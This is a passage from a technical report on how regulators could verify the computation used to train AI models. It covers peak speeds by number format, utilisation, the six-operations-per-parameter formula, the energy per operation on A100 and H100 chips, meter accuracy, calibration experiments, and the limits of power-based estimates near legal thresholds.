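A utilisation figure is a share of some peak speed, and a chip has several. NVIDIA publishes these peaks for the A100:

| Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|
| fp32 (32-bit) | 19.5 |
| TF32 (a shortened version of fp32) | 156 |
| fp16 or bf16 (16-bit) | 312 |
| int8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 624 |

The first step increases speed eightfold because fp32 calculations run on the chip's general-purpose units, while the other formats use Tensor Cores, which are built for matrix multiplication. Each later step doubles the speed. Developers use int8 mainly to run finished models, so 312 trillion is the usual peak for training on A100s. Newer chips can also train in shorter formats, such as 8-bit on the H100. The GB200 adds a 4-bit format whose peak speed is four times that of its 16-bit format.

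In practice, shorter formats speed up chips by less than this. Pedersen and colleagues timed large matrix multiplications on a GB200 and found that the 16-bit format was 1.8 times as fast as TF32 instead of 2 times, the 8-bit format 3.3 times instead of 4, and the 4-bit format 6.1 times instead of 8. The gain in a full training run can be even smaller. During one run on 6,144 GB200s, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit only, and the number of operations per second stayed roughly the same. MFU rose only because it was now measured against the lower 16-bit peak.

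So a verifier cannot multiply a utilisation figure from a 16-bit run by an 8-bit peak. That would double the estimate even if the 8-bit format had made the run only slightly faster. The opposite mistake is also possible, because *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, and utilisation on that scale can exceed 100%.

If the same chips use several formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest one. They accept that this may overstate the total, because they would rather overestimate a model than miss one. This is reasonable for deciding which developers to look at more closely, but it would be a poor basis for accusing one of breaking a limit.

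### Checking the result against the model and its data

The Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token gives a second count that does not depend on utilisation. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, for a total of six. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam, the formula counts only the active parameters.

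In Erben and colleagues' comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less than the more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Beam is a good test because Reflection published the figures needed for both methods. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its main phase, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The report uses a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second for each chip, so the 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 21.9 days at full speed. The run therefore achieved about 13% of peak. This is close to the 14% calculated from the reported MFU and interruptions, so Reflection's figures are consistent with each other.

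An outsider who had only the chip list and assumed 40% utilisation would have calculated 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations for the main phase, three times the count from the model and data. That estimate would put this phase alone above the European threshold, when the actual count was a third of the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, but the gap can be wider when the verifier has to guess the utilisation, as in this example.

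The direction of a disagreement helps to explain it. If the model and data imply an implausibly high utilisation of the declared chips, for instance above 60%, the operator may have used a shorter number format, more chips or more time than it declared. The verifier may also have used the wrong parameter count. If the verifier used all 501 billion of Beam's parameters, the formula would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, almost three times what the chips could do at full speed, so the mistake would be obvious.

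If the model and data account for much less computation than the chips were expected to perform, the run may have been inefficient or broken down often, or the chips may have spent time on recomputation, abandoned experiments or other work, including work the operator did not declare. A verifier who expected 40% would find Beam's 13% suspicious, and could confirm the innocent explanation only from the logs of its interruptions and its measured speed.

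### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes these estimates harder. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can use most of the chips.

Text generation is often memory-bound because the model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. When an H100 applies a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 parameters to a single text, it performs only about one operation per byte. The roofline limit is then 3.4 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of peak. If the chip works on 64 texts at once, it can use each parameter 64 times per read, and the limit rises to 21% of peak.

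Reflection used about 10,500 chips for Beam's reinforcement learning over roughly four weeks, more than twice the chip-days of the main training phase. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the largest configuration had 8,576 chips generating text and 1,920 updating the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six, according to the formulas in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure.

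These numbers allow a rough estimate of the cluster's average utilisation. If the model trained exactly once on every token it generated, the four fifths of the chips that generated text would perform only a quarter of the operations. Each would run at about one thirteenth of the utilisation of a training chip. With the training chips at an assumed 15%, the average for the whole cluster would be below 4%, and a verifier who assumed 40% would overstate the total number of operations about tenfold. The true average was probably higher, because the generating chips also had to read instructions and the output of software tools, and they may have produced attempts that Reflection did not train on.

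The verifier also has to decide which of these operations count as training. Erben and colleagues discuss AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It needed about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it, so counting self-play increases the total more than 500-fold. They would include it, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. By the same reasoning, the text that Beam generated during reinforcement learning would count. Reflection also used a separate, fixed model to review some of the attempts. Under the proposal, the operations for these reviews would count, but not those used to train the reviewing model.

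Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of data that a developer could reuse to train other models. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with a recital of the AI Act that lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the total. The estimate is easier if the operator uses separate chips for generating text and for training, as Reflection did. The verifier can then apply a different utilisation to each group and leave one out if the rule requires it.

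## Why does the same energy buy different amounts of computation?

The figure of 3.3 picojoules (pJ) per useful operation for the example cluster relied on the servers' rated power and an assumed utilisation. The actual energy per operation depends on the number format, the values of the numbers, where the chip stores them, the chip's voltage, and how much power goes to things other than computing.

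### The power equation

A chip contains billions of transistors, which act as tiny switches. When part of a circuit switches from 0 to 1, it fills with electric charge, and the energy this takes is proportional to the square of the voltage. The power of the whole chip is:

Power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency + static power

Capacitance is the charge the circuits hold per volt. Activity is the share of that capacitance that switches in one clock cycle, and clock frequency is the number of cycles per second. Together with voltage, these three factors determine the switching power. The chip also draws static power whether or not it is computing, partly because transistors leak a little current even when they are off.

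In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham use this formula to work out the cost of an operation. If a chip completes N operations in each clock cycle, its operation rate is N × clock frequency. Replacing the frequency with operation rate ÷ N gives:

Power = r × operation rate + overhead power

r = activity × (capacitance ÷ N) × voltage²

Here r is the energy that each additional operation takes. Overhead power is the static power plus any other power that doesn't depend on the number of operations, such as power for cooling.

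The clock frequency no longer appears in r. A chip with twice the clock frequency uses twice the switching power, but it also completes twice as many operations, so each operation uses the same amount of energy. Voltage stays in the formula because it determines how much energy each switch uses. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so frequency still affects r indirectly.

Suppose each operation adds r = 1 pJ and the overhead is 80 watts. At 200 trillion operations per second, the chip draws 200 + 80 = 280 watts, or 1.4 pJ per operation. At half that rate it draws 180 watts, which is 64% of the power, or 1.8 pJ per operation. Low utilisation therefore raises the average energy per operation.

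### Four factors that change the energy per operation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested an A100 with all 60 combinations of five number formats, two arrangements of the data in memory and six sets of values. For each combination, the chip repeatedly multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices for about 1.5 seconds. Each multiplication takes 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations, so they knew exactly how many operations the chip had performed, and they read the energy used from a counter built into the chip. They shuffled the order of the tests and regularly repeated a reference test to guard against slow changes in temperature.

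The table gives a median ratio for each factor. Each ratio is the highest energy per operation divided by the lowest, among cells that differ only in that factor.

| Factor | Range | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit whole numbers to 32-bit numbers | 13.5 |
| Values | All zeros to constantly changing bits | 1.88 |
| Location of the data | On-chip cache or main memory | 1.04 |
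| Voltage | About 10% above or below normal | About 1.5 (assumed) |

Number format has by far the largest effect. Measured energy ranged from 0.786 pJ per operation for multiplying 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers (fp32). Shorter numbers need less circuitry and let the chip complete more operations per cycle. The A100 also does not use its Tensor Cores for fp32, which probably explains part of the gap. At 19.5 pJ per operation, running at the chip's fp32 peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second takes 380 watts, close to its rated 400 watts. A high power reading therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a chip is performing many operations.

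The values affect energy use because circuits switch less when they handle the same bits repeatedly. Of the six sets, the one that used the least energy was all zeros, and the one that used the most was a checkerboard of two patterns in which every bit flips from one number to the next. The other four were matrices with only four different values, matrices with half their columns set to zero, and two kinds of random numbers. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, the random values used about as much energy as the checkerboard. One of the random sets was meant to resemble the numbers in a real model, so ordinary training probably falls near the top of the range.

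Earlier work found a similar effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022), an A100's power varied by up to 67% when it performed the same 64-bit multiplication with different values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip was also about 4% slower with random values than with fixed ones, so the energy per operation rose by roughly 74%. The same paper describes experiments by Gregersen and colleagues (2024) in which power changed by nearly 40%. The running time in their main tests stayed the same to the microsecond, so timing the work would not have revealed the difference.

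The location of the data had little effect on energy use in the 60-cell test, although accessing main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as accessing on-chip memory. The researchers compared a single set of matrices, which could stay in the A100's 40-megabyte cache, with a rotation of eight sets, which the chip had to keep fetching from main memory. Large matrix multiplications perform many operations for each number they read, which spreads the energy used by each read across them. The researchers expect a much larger effect in memory-bound work, so a verifier should not apply the 4% to the text generation in reinforcement learning.

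The voltage factor is an estimate because the computing centre did not let the researchers fix the clock frequency, which the chip kept between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. The researchers assumed that the voltage can move about 10% in either direction, which changes the energy by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

Multiplying the three measured factors predicts a 26.5-fold range, close to the 24.8-fold range between the cells that used the least and the most energy per operation, so the factors act almost independently. Three more A100s gave results within 2–3%, but other chip models could differ more. Real workloads can also differ from plain matrix multiplication. When the researchers ran part of a trained language model, mostly with 8-bit numbers, each additional operation used 2.5 to 3.2 pJ, compared with 0.53 pJ in a plain 8-bit multiplication of zeros.

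### How many operations does 100 kilojoules buy?

If the verifier knows that the A100 used the fp16 format, the measured range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. Suppose the meter records 100 kilojoules, which an A100 at its rated 400 watts uses in just over four minutes:

- At 1.10 pJ: 100,000 ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻¹²) = 9.1 × 10¹⁶ operations
- At 2.19 pJ: 100,000 ÷ (2.19 × 10⁻¹²) = 4.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

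The number of operations differs by a factor of two even though the chip, the format and the energy are the same. If the verifier didn't know the format, the number could be anywhere from 5.1 × 10¹⁵ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷. This uncertainty is a large part of why so much computation can stay hidden despite a power reading.

These figures are averages for a busy chip and include its overhead power. They are lower than the 3.3 pJ calculated for the H100 cluster, even though the H100 is more efficient, because the cluster figure includes whole servers and assumes only 40% utilisation.

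### How much power does an idle chip use?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* also reports the power draw of an idle A100. The researchers took five readings in each of five idle states. The lowest was 62.9 watts, when the chip was cold and no program had started using it. The highest was 96.2 watts, immediately after heavy work, and the draw fell to 76.5 watts over the next four readings as the chip settled.

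The 33-watt difference per chip would come to 3.3 megawatts across 100,000 chips, enough to run about 2,500 H100s and their servers. A power meter doesn't show which idle state the chips are in, so a verifier who subtracts a fixed idle figure from the reading could make a noticeable error.

Overhead also explains why energy per operation can be stated in two ways. When the researchers added 16-bit multiplications of zeros to a ten-second test, each extra operation raised energy use by 0.77 pJ. Dividing the total energy of the same kind of calculation by its number of operations gives a figure 0.39 pJ higher, because the total includes energy the chip would have used anyway. A verifier needs the higher, average figure to estimate how much a cluster computed in total, and the lower one to estimate how much extra computation a small amount of unexplained energy could support.

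### Rated and measured power of whole servers

The other parts of a server add to this overhead. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power use of an H100 server with eight chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, but it peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts while training a language model and at 8.48 kilowatts in a stress test of all its processors.

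| Workload | Median power | Duration | Energy | How busy the chips were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| Image classifier, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh | 36% |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh | 77% |
| Language model (Llama 2, 13 billion parameters) | 7.92 kW | 8 hours | 62 kWh | 93% |
| Stress test | 8.43 kW | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh | 100% |

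The last column shows how busy the chips were according to monitoring software, which is different from their share of peak speed.

The two image classifier runs differed only in batch size, the number of images the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Both went through the same images 200 times, so they needed about the same number of operations. With the smaller batches, the chips spent much of their time waiting. The server drew less power but ran five times as long, so it used four times as much energy. Its idle draw alone would account for 50 kilowatt-hours of the longer run and 10 of the shorter one. A verifier who converted energy to operations at the same rate for both runs would conclude that the slower run had performed four times as many operations.

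*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) combined these measurements with data from a cloud provider. Across nine workloads, average power ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kilowatts per server, so none averaged more than 76% of the rating. One workload, training a version of GPT-3 on 64 servers, averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server. This suggests the gap between rated and actual power also exists in larger clusters.

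At 7.79 kilowatts each, the example cluster's 12,500 servers would draw 97 megawatts instead of about 130. A verifier who divided those 97 megawatts by the rated 1.3 kilowatts per chip would estimate 75,000 chips instead of the actual 100,000. If utilisation stayed at 40%, the energy per useful operation would also fall from 3.3 to about 2.5 picojoules.

Newer systems can briefly draw more than their rated power, whereas planners usually expect data centre equipment in general to need 25% to 50% less. Bizo (2025), in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, an analysis for the data centre advisory organisation Uptime Institute, estimates that a rack of GB200 chips rated at a maximum of 132 kilowatts can jump to more than 150. Its average power should stay below the rating. A single reading taken during a jump could therefore make an AI site look larger than it is.

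### Why operators limit their chips' power

Operators can cap each chip's power, which makes it run at a lower clock frequency. A lower frequency allows a lower voltage, and because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, power can fall faster than speed.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chose a power limit per chip for a cluster of about 83,000 GB200s with a budget of 150 megawatts. Each chip can use up to 1,200 watts. The table compares three limits, with values at the highest limit set to 100. Speed and cluster output come from simulations Meta ran before the chips arrived, and operations per joule are calculated from the speed and the power limit.

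| Power limit per chip | Speed per chip | Operations per joule, chip only | Output of the whole cluster on the same power budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 watts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 watts | 95 | 114 | 109 |
| 900 watts | 88 | 117 | 106 |

A chip performs the most operations per joule at a power limit of 900 watts, but the cluster is most efficient at a limit of about 1,000 watts. With a lower limit, Meta can fit more chips into the same power budget. But each additional chip also needs network equipment, processors and fans, whose power use does not fall with the chip's limit. Below about 1,000 watts, this overhead outweighs the gain from adding chips.

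How much a lower power limit slows training depends on the workload. It mainly slows large matrix multiplications and leaves communication between chips mostly unaffected. Memory speed stays the same down to 1,000 watts but is 15% lower at 800 watts. A run that spends much of its time moving data may therefore lose little speed under a moderate limit.

Meta first planned for a limit of 960 watts per chip. After measuring the installed racks, its engineers raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by an estimated 2–3%. Meta's control software also lowers the limits temporarily when part of the electrical system nears its capacity. The energy per operation can therefore change during a training run, even if the hardware and the model stay the same.

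A verifier who doesn't know the chips' power limit could also miscount them. Meta calculated that its power budget would support 86,000 chips at 960 watts each or 74,000 at 1,200. A verifier who assumed the full 1,200 watts when the site used the lower limit would undercount the chips by 14%.

### How accurate are the meters?

The most convenient power readings come from sensors built into the chips. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied these sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA chips and had physical access to about 20, so they could compare readings with an external meter. NVIDIA promised accuracy to within 5 watts, but the researchers found that the error was usually within 5% of the reading. On an H100 running at its rated 700 watts, a 5% error would be 35 watts.

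Gaps in sampling can cause larger errors. The A100's sensor measures power during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. The H100's does the same in one of its two settings and gives an average over a full second in the other. If a chip's power changes quickly, the sensor may measure mostly the high moments or mostly the low ones. In one test on an A100, Yang and colleagues alternated between high and low power in a 100-millisecond cycle. The error in the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30% across trials. Adding short delays, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%.

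Low sampling rates are a particular problem for short calculations. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external meter as an alternative, notes that researchers have had to make their calculations run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings. The 60-cell A100 test reduced this problem by running each calculation for about 1.5 seconds. NVIDIA does not state how accurate the A100's energy counter is, so the researchers who ran the test assumed a 5% error, the figure for much older chips. The ratios between cells are probably more reliable than the absolute values, because Yang and colleagues found that each chip's sensor is wrong by a nearly constant proportion.

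Readings taken further up the power supply also contain errors. Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks were consistently too high. They checked them against an oscilloscope connected to one rack and sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks. They corrected the readings by using the 70th percentile of each minute's values, which matched the panel sensors most closely.

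Random errors largely cancel out over many chips and several weeks, but a constant bias does not. If a meter reads 5% too high at a site drawing 130 megawatts, it overstates the site's power draw by 6.5 megawatts, enough to run 5,000 H100s and their servers at rated power.

### What cooling and power conversion add

An external meter on the power supply lets a verifier avoid relying on the operator's chips, but it also records energy that never reaches a chip. In Meta's planning figures for a rack of 36 GB200s, the chips and their memory account for 34.6 of 56 kilowatts, before Meta allows for parts not all peaking at once. The power supplies lose about 4% when they convert alternating to direct current, and separate cooling units for the rack need another 1.6 kilowatts. Across Meta's cluster, the 150-megawatt budget comes to about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, nearly twice the 960-watt limit for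 each chip.

This budget seems to exclude the buildings' own cooling, for which Meta planned 0.3 megawatts for every 2.7 megawatts of IT power. In summer, cooling sometimes needed more power than that. The same training run can therefore use more electricity in July than in January, and a verifier who applies the same PUE all year would mistake the extra electricity for extra computation.

The boundary between computing and cooling isn't always clear. Newkirk and colleagues note that an H100 server contains 12 fan modules, and a meter on the server counts their power as IT power. Liquid cooling can move some of this work to equipment outside the server. The site might then use less electricity in total but have a higher PUE, because its IT power has fallen. A verifier who uses the PUE of a site with a different kind of cooling could therefore misjudge the IT power, even if the meter for the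 whole site is accurate.

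## How accurate have power-based estimates been in tests?

Ordinary training falls within only part of the wide range of energy per operation measured on the A100, so a verifier can try to calibrate an estimate. The verifier runs training workloads with a known number of operations, measures their energy use, and applies the resulting energy per operation to workloads whose code it cannot see. One researcher has tried this twice. The typical error was about 5% in the first test, on a hobbyist's computer, and 10–15% in the second, on two data centre chips.

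### A test on a single-board computer

The first test used NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that draws at most 25 watts at its default setting and contains a graphics chip of the same generation as the A100. The researcher recorded the combined power of the ordinary processor and the graphics chip, and the share of time in which the memory controller was active.

The workloads came from a script that trained small language models on random tokens for a set number of steps. The researcher varied features such as the number of layers and the length of the texts. A counting tool in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, calculated the true number of operations from the matrix dimensions. The researcher tried 26 versions of the script and used only the 21 that kept the chip busy at least 80% of the time.

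To get an estimate, the researcher subtracted the idle draw of 0.64 watts, the energy for moving data and a fixed overhead, then divided the rest by the energy per operation. The researcher used fourteen of the workloads to calibrate these constants and the other seven to test them, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

The estimates were off by 4.5% on average. Overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, so the average signed error was −0.4%. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one of the seven test workloads was off by more than 10%. All the workloads used 32-bit numbers, so the test didn't cover differences in number format, the factor with the largest effect on energy per operation.

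### A test on two V100s

The second test used two V100s, the type of chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Each chip held a full copy of the model and trained on its own share of the data. After every step, the chips averaged their adjustments to the parameters over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips. The traffic on this link was a third signal, alongside power and memory activity. The estimator was:

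Operations = (net energy − memory energy − link energy − overhead energy) ÷ energy per operation

- Net energy is what the two chips used above their idle draw.
- Memory energy is the number of terabytes moved to or from memory, multiplied by the energy per terabyte.
- Link energy is the same calculation for data sent between the chips.
- Overhead energy is a fixed overhead power, which any job adds to the idle draw, multiplied by the duration.

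Calibration provides the two energies per terabyte, the overhead power, and the energy per operation. The overhead power is hard to determine because no workload keeps a chip active without making it compute.

Suppose the chips use 100 kilojoules above idle, of which 10 go to memory, 2 to the link and 8 to overhead. At 2 picojoules per operation, the remaining 80 kilojoules correspond to 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. If this workload actually needs 2.2 picojoules per operation, the chips performed 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the estimate is 10% too high.

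The researcher started with 91 simulated training workloads, dropped three that did not keep the chips busy enough, and recorded each of the other 88 ten times. All 88 used 16-bit numbers. The researcher then split the workloads at random 200 times, each time using two thirds for calibration and one third for testing.

| Estimator | Signals | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Power, memory and link | 15.1% |
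| Linear formula | Power and memory | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | Power, memory and link | 10.4% |

These are medians, so half of the workloads had larger errors. With the three-signal formula, many estimates were off by more than 20%. The neural network had two layers of 32 units and also used the workload's duration and ratios between the signals. One version estimated the operations directly and another corrected the power-only formula. Both had the same median error.

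When the researcher chose workloads to mislead the estimators, the median error rose to about 25% in the most effective case, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the easiest estimator to mislead, although it was the most accurate on other workloads.

### Why did extra signals make the formula worse?

Each extra signal adds a constant that the calibration has to fit. Energy, memory traffic and link traffic probably rose together in these workloads, since a longer run increases all three. If so, a high value for energy per operation and a low one for energy per terabyte can fit the calibration data about as well as the reverse. The best-fitting combination may then give poor estimates for new workloads.

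The memory signal was also crude. The V100 reports how often its memory interface is active, but not how much data it moves. The researcher estimated the traffic from this activity using the maximum bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, which gives too high a figure whenever the interface is active but not moving data at full speed. Removing only the link signal left the error at 15.1%, so the memory signal probably reduced accuracy more than the link signal did.

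A power reading includes the energy used to move data, so the power-only formula's energy per operation includes the average energy used for memory traffic. This works as long as new workloads move about as much data per operation as the calibration workloads did, but text generation during reinforcement learning moves far more.

The neural network may have done better because it could let the energy per operation change with the other signals. But the researcher did not train a network on power alone, so the improvement could also have come from the network's greater flexibility.

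### How far do these results apply to a real cluster?

V100s are several generations old and could not train in formats shorter than 16-bit. Newer chips can mix 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers in one run, so a single calibrated value for energy per operation may be less accurate for them. The test also used two chips with no cluster network, and its runs did not include crashes like those that interrupted Reflection's Beam run. In a large cluster, chips continue to draw power while they wait for each other or for a restart.

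The models were trained on random data, so they had nothing to learn and their parameters may have differed from those of a real model. A calibration on random data could therefore be wrong for real training, although the A100 tests with different values suggest the difference would be modest.

The power readings came from sensors built into the chips, which the operator of a real cluster would control. Yang and colleagues, whose sample included four V100s, report that these sensors have errors of around 5%. A constant error would have cancelled out in this experiment. If a sensor always reads 5% too high, the calibrated energy per operation is also 5% too high, and the estimated number of operations is still correct. A verifier who calibrates with one meter and then reads a different one at the operator's site can't rely on this cancellation.

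The test workloads also came from the same script as the calibration workloads, so the 10.4% figure applies to new variations of the same kind of training. The researcher compared several estimators on the same data and reported the best, which usually makes the result look slightly better than it would on fresh data.

The figures for misleading workloads are even less certain, because one person both built the estimators and chose those workloads. A separate team with more time might have found larger errors, so 41% is not an upper limit on the error, and the theoretical worst case has to be calculated differently.

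### Working from speed to power

A larger set of measurements helps to explain where the errors come from. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, worked in the opposite direction and predicted a chip's power from its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). They wanted to add power to the simulators that engineers use to plan training runs. They trained three families of language models on six types of chip, five from NVIDIA and one from AMD, in almost 3,000 runs. For each type, they fitted a straight line:

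Power = fixed power + slope × MFU

Fitting one line per type of chip gave average errors in power of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the average error to about 1%. The 1% figure comes from the same runs used to fit the lines, so the error on new workloads would probably be higher.

On the A100, the errors around the single line had a standard deviation of 12.5% of the chip's average power. Repeating an identical run changed the power by only about 1%, so most of the error came from differences between workloads. A verifier who knows the number format and batch size could remove much of this error.

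When a verifier uses the line in reverse to estimate operations from power, an error in power becomes a larger percentage error in operations, because much of the chip's power does not depend on how much it computes. For the A100, the average error in power was 11%, or 34 watts at the 307 watts that the chip drew with the largest batches. The line rises by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of MFU, so 34 watts correspond to 7.5 points. The average MFU for these batches was 28%, so the verifier would misjudge the number of operations by about 27%.

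The relationship fails completely for very small batches. With one text per batch, the A100 reached an MFU of 0.4% but drew 189 watts, and each operation took roughly 40 times as much energy as with batches of 128 texts. An honest developer would have little reason to train a large model this way. However, generating text one token at a time is also limited by memory speed, so Enskat and Wiesner expect their line to fail there too.

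They also compared two of the chips' sensors with an external meter. The readings rose and fell together almost exactly, differing only by a constant amount for the power used by the rest of the computer. This suggests that an external meter could replace the chip's own sensor, at least for one chip in one machine.

### Which errors average out?

The typical random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements, but a bias remains however many measurements the verifier takes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* makes this distinction when it assumes a perfect meter, noting that random meter noise shrinks the longer the verifier watches but uncertainty about the energy per operation remains.

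Performance differences between individual chips average out over a cluster, but they persist over time. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured supposedly identical chips at five large computing centres and found that their performance varied by 8% on average and by 22% at most. *PAL* (2024), a study of how to schedule work on such clusters, attributes the variation to manufacturing, cooling, and limits on power and temperature, and reports that it persists across days and times of day. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) points out that operators therefore need to test each chip only once.

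These studies concern speed, but some of the same causes affect energy. Suppose the energy per operation has a standard deviation of 8% between chips. The standard deviation of the average over 100,000 chips would be only 0.03%. But if the verifier calibrated on only two chips, the calibrated value would typically be off by 5.7%, and more measurements at the operator's site would not correct it. Calibrating on 100 randomly chosen chips would reduce this error to 0.8%.

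The main error in the V100 test came from the mismatch between a new workload and the calibration workloads, and this error does not shrink as the cluster grows. In a large training run, all the chips work on the same model, so if that model needs 10% more energy per operation than the verifier assumes, the estimate is 10% too high whether the run uses 100 chips or 100,000. The mismatch can average out over many different workloads, as it did on the Jetson, so a verifier might estimate a site's total computation over a year of varied work more accurately than the size of its largest run.

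Recomputation is another source of bias. The European Commission lets developers leave it out of their compute count, but a power meter still records the energy it uses. If the calibration workloads did not include recomputation, a run with full recomputation would appear about a third larger than it was.

| Source of error | Shrinks with longer measurement? | Shrinks with more chips? | How a verifier could reduce it |
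|---|---|---|---|
| Random meter noise | Yes | Yes | Longer records |
| Differences between chips | No | Yes | Calibration on many chips |
| Bias in the site's meter | No | No | A second, independent meter |
| Workload unlike the calibration workloads | No | No | Calibration on the declared workload |
| Recomputation | No | No | Access to the code or chip counters |

### What does a 10% error mean near a legal threshold?

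A median error of 10.4% leaves a wide range of cases uncertain. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 15%, and one estimate in 20 is off by more than 30%.

If a regulator wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a developer whose run ended exactly at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it can act only on estimates above about 1.25 × 10²⁵. It would then miss about half of the runs that used 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. To clear a developer with the same confidence, the regulator would need an estimate below about 7.5 × 10²⁴. For estimates between these values, it would need other evidence, such as the model's size and the amount of training data.

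The developer's own figure may be no more precise. Under the European Commission's 30% margin, a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵. A verifier whose estimate is 25% higher than the declared figure has therefore not shown that the developer lied. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines setting this margin are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The FAQ also says that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that they will.

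For the largest runs, a 10% error hardly matters. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000-chip cluster does 10% of the computation needed to reach the European threshold in about seven hours, and its 90-day run exceeds the threshold by far more than the error in a calibrated estimate. The error matters most under a treaty that caps training runs, because developers would have a reason to train up to the limit. Such a treaty could require closer inspection of any run whose estimate reaches, say, 75% of the cap.

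## How much hidden computation could a power reading fail to exclude?

The V100 test did not establish an upper limit on the error. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate the worst case in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* Their hidden-compute bound, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power reading cannot exclude, divided by the most the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. On an A100, β is 1.16 for a verifier who has only a meter and a confirmed number format. It falls to 0.059 with several further checks and assumptions, but nobody can yet carry out all of the checks.

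### What the calculation assumes

The verifier reads the total energy from a trusted meter outside the chip. The operator can't alter the readings, and the researchers treat the meter as perfect. The operator controls everything else, including the values in the calculations, the number formats, the clock frequency and the idle state of the chip.

The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran. If it didn't, the energy and machine time attributed to it could have gone to hidden work. On an A100, each declared 16-bit operation that never ran could leave up to 2.19 picojoules (pJ) unaccounted for, enough for about four of the lowest-energy hidden operations. The verifier can't confirm from power readings that the work ran, so it needs a separate check, such as re-execution.

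In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier would check training by picking random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model), rerunning the training between them and comparing the results. It would check inference by rerunning a random sample of prompts. The comparison is difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a correct computation may not match its rerun exactly, and that small differences can accumulate over a whole training run.

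An exact match is possible for most inference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models with ordinary software and got identical results whenever the chip type, the software, the batch size (the number of texts the chip processes at once) and the way the model was split between chips stayed the same. Some models with compressed parameters were exceptions because their software added up partial results in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier would not need to own the same chips.

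Exact matching can reveal some hidden work, because extra texts in a batch usually change the rounding in the computations for the declared texts. But with prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

Matching results don't prove that the operator counted its operations correctly. The operator might declare the same work more than once, or count operations that contribute nothing to the result. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier look for duplicates, inspect the code for unused computation and check intermediate results as well as final ones. They expect inspecting the code to be the hardest of these.

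### Why one energy total fits many workloads

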